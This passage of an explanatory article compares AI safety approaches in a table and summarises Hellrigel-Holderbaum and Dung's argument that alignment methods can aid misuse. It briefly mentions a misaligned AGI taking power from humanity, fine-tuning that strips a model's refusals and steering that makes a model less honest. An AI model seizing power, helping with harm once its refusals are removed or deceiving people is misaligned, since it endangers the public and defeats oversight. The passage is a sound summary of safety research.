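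| Approach | What has to be true | Does it replace alignment work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal technology | People control how much power AI gets, and barriers hold | Partly, until systems can get past the barriers |
| Instructions only | Training produces reliable obedience, and operators use it well | No, though it avoids choosing values for the machine |
| Legal rights | Peaceful trade is worth more to the AI than force | In principle, if the AI has stable aims and can bargain |
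| Slowing down | Rivals join in, and somebody uses the extra time | No, unless the slowdown becomes a lasting ban |

### When alignment helps the wrong people

All of this assumes that alignment makes AI safer, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it may also make AI more dangerous. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to humans in virtually every intellectual ability. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, but an aligned one might help its operators take power if they wanted to. Misalignment would hinder someone planning a dictatorship, because they need a system that reliably follows the plan.

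Whether alignment increases the risk of misuse depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that serves one company or government may disregard everyone else's interests, but one that gives weight to everybody's interests would not. Alignment itself therefore need not increase misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current methods plausibly do, because techniques that train a model towards good behaviour can also train it towards bad behaviour.

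They point out that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone do this. Training on human feedback aims to make models helpful and honest, but a helpful, honest model also gives better advice to a poisoner. Training the model to refuse such requests helps only partly, because users keep finding ways around the refusals. Another technique changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns, such as one associated with honesty, into its internal activity, but it can also be used to make a model less honest.

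Many researchers share the worry about misuse. In the interviews analysed in *analyze transcripts*, 17 participants said misuse concerned them more than misaligned AGI. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of respondents named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

Leaving AI misaligned to frustrate dictators would be a mistake. A misaligned system may still help with a single destructive act, such as designing a weapon, even if nobody could rely on it for a long campaign. And a powerful system that its owners cannot control is hardly safer for everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment. They look for research that lowers the risk of either misalignment or misuse without raising the other, such as giving systems goals with clear limits in time and scope, so that they have less use for power. They also want methods that resist tampering,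 control measures that do not depend on a model's goals, and above all good governance.

Their argument affects which alignment work people should do first. Work that only makes a system more obedient adds to the power of whoever controls it, so that work needs to come with rules about who may control the system. Work on detecting hidden goals, or on making a system stop when its task is done, would give a would-be dictator much less power.
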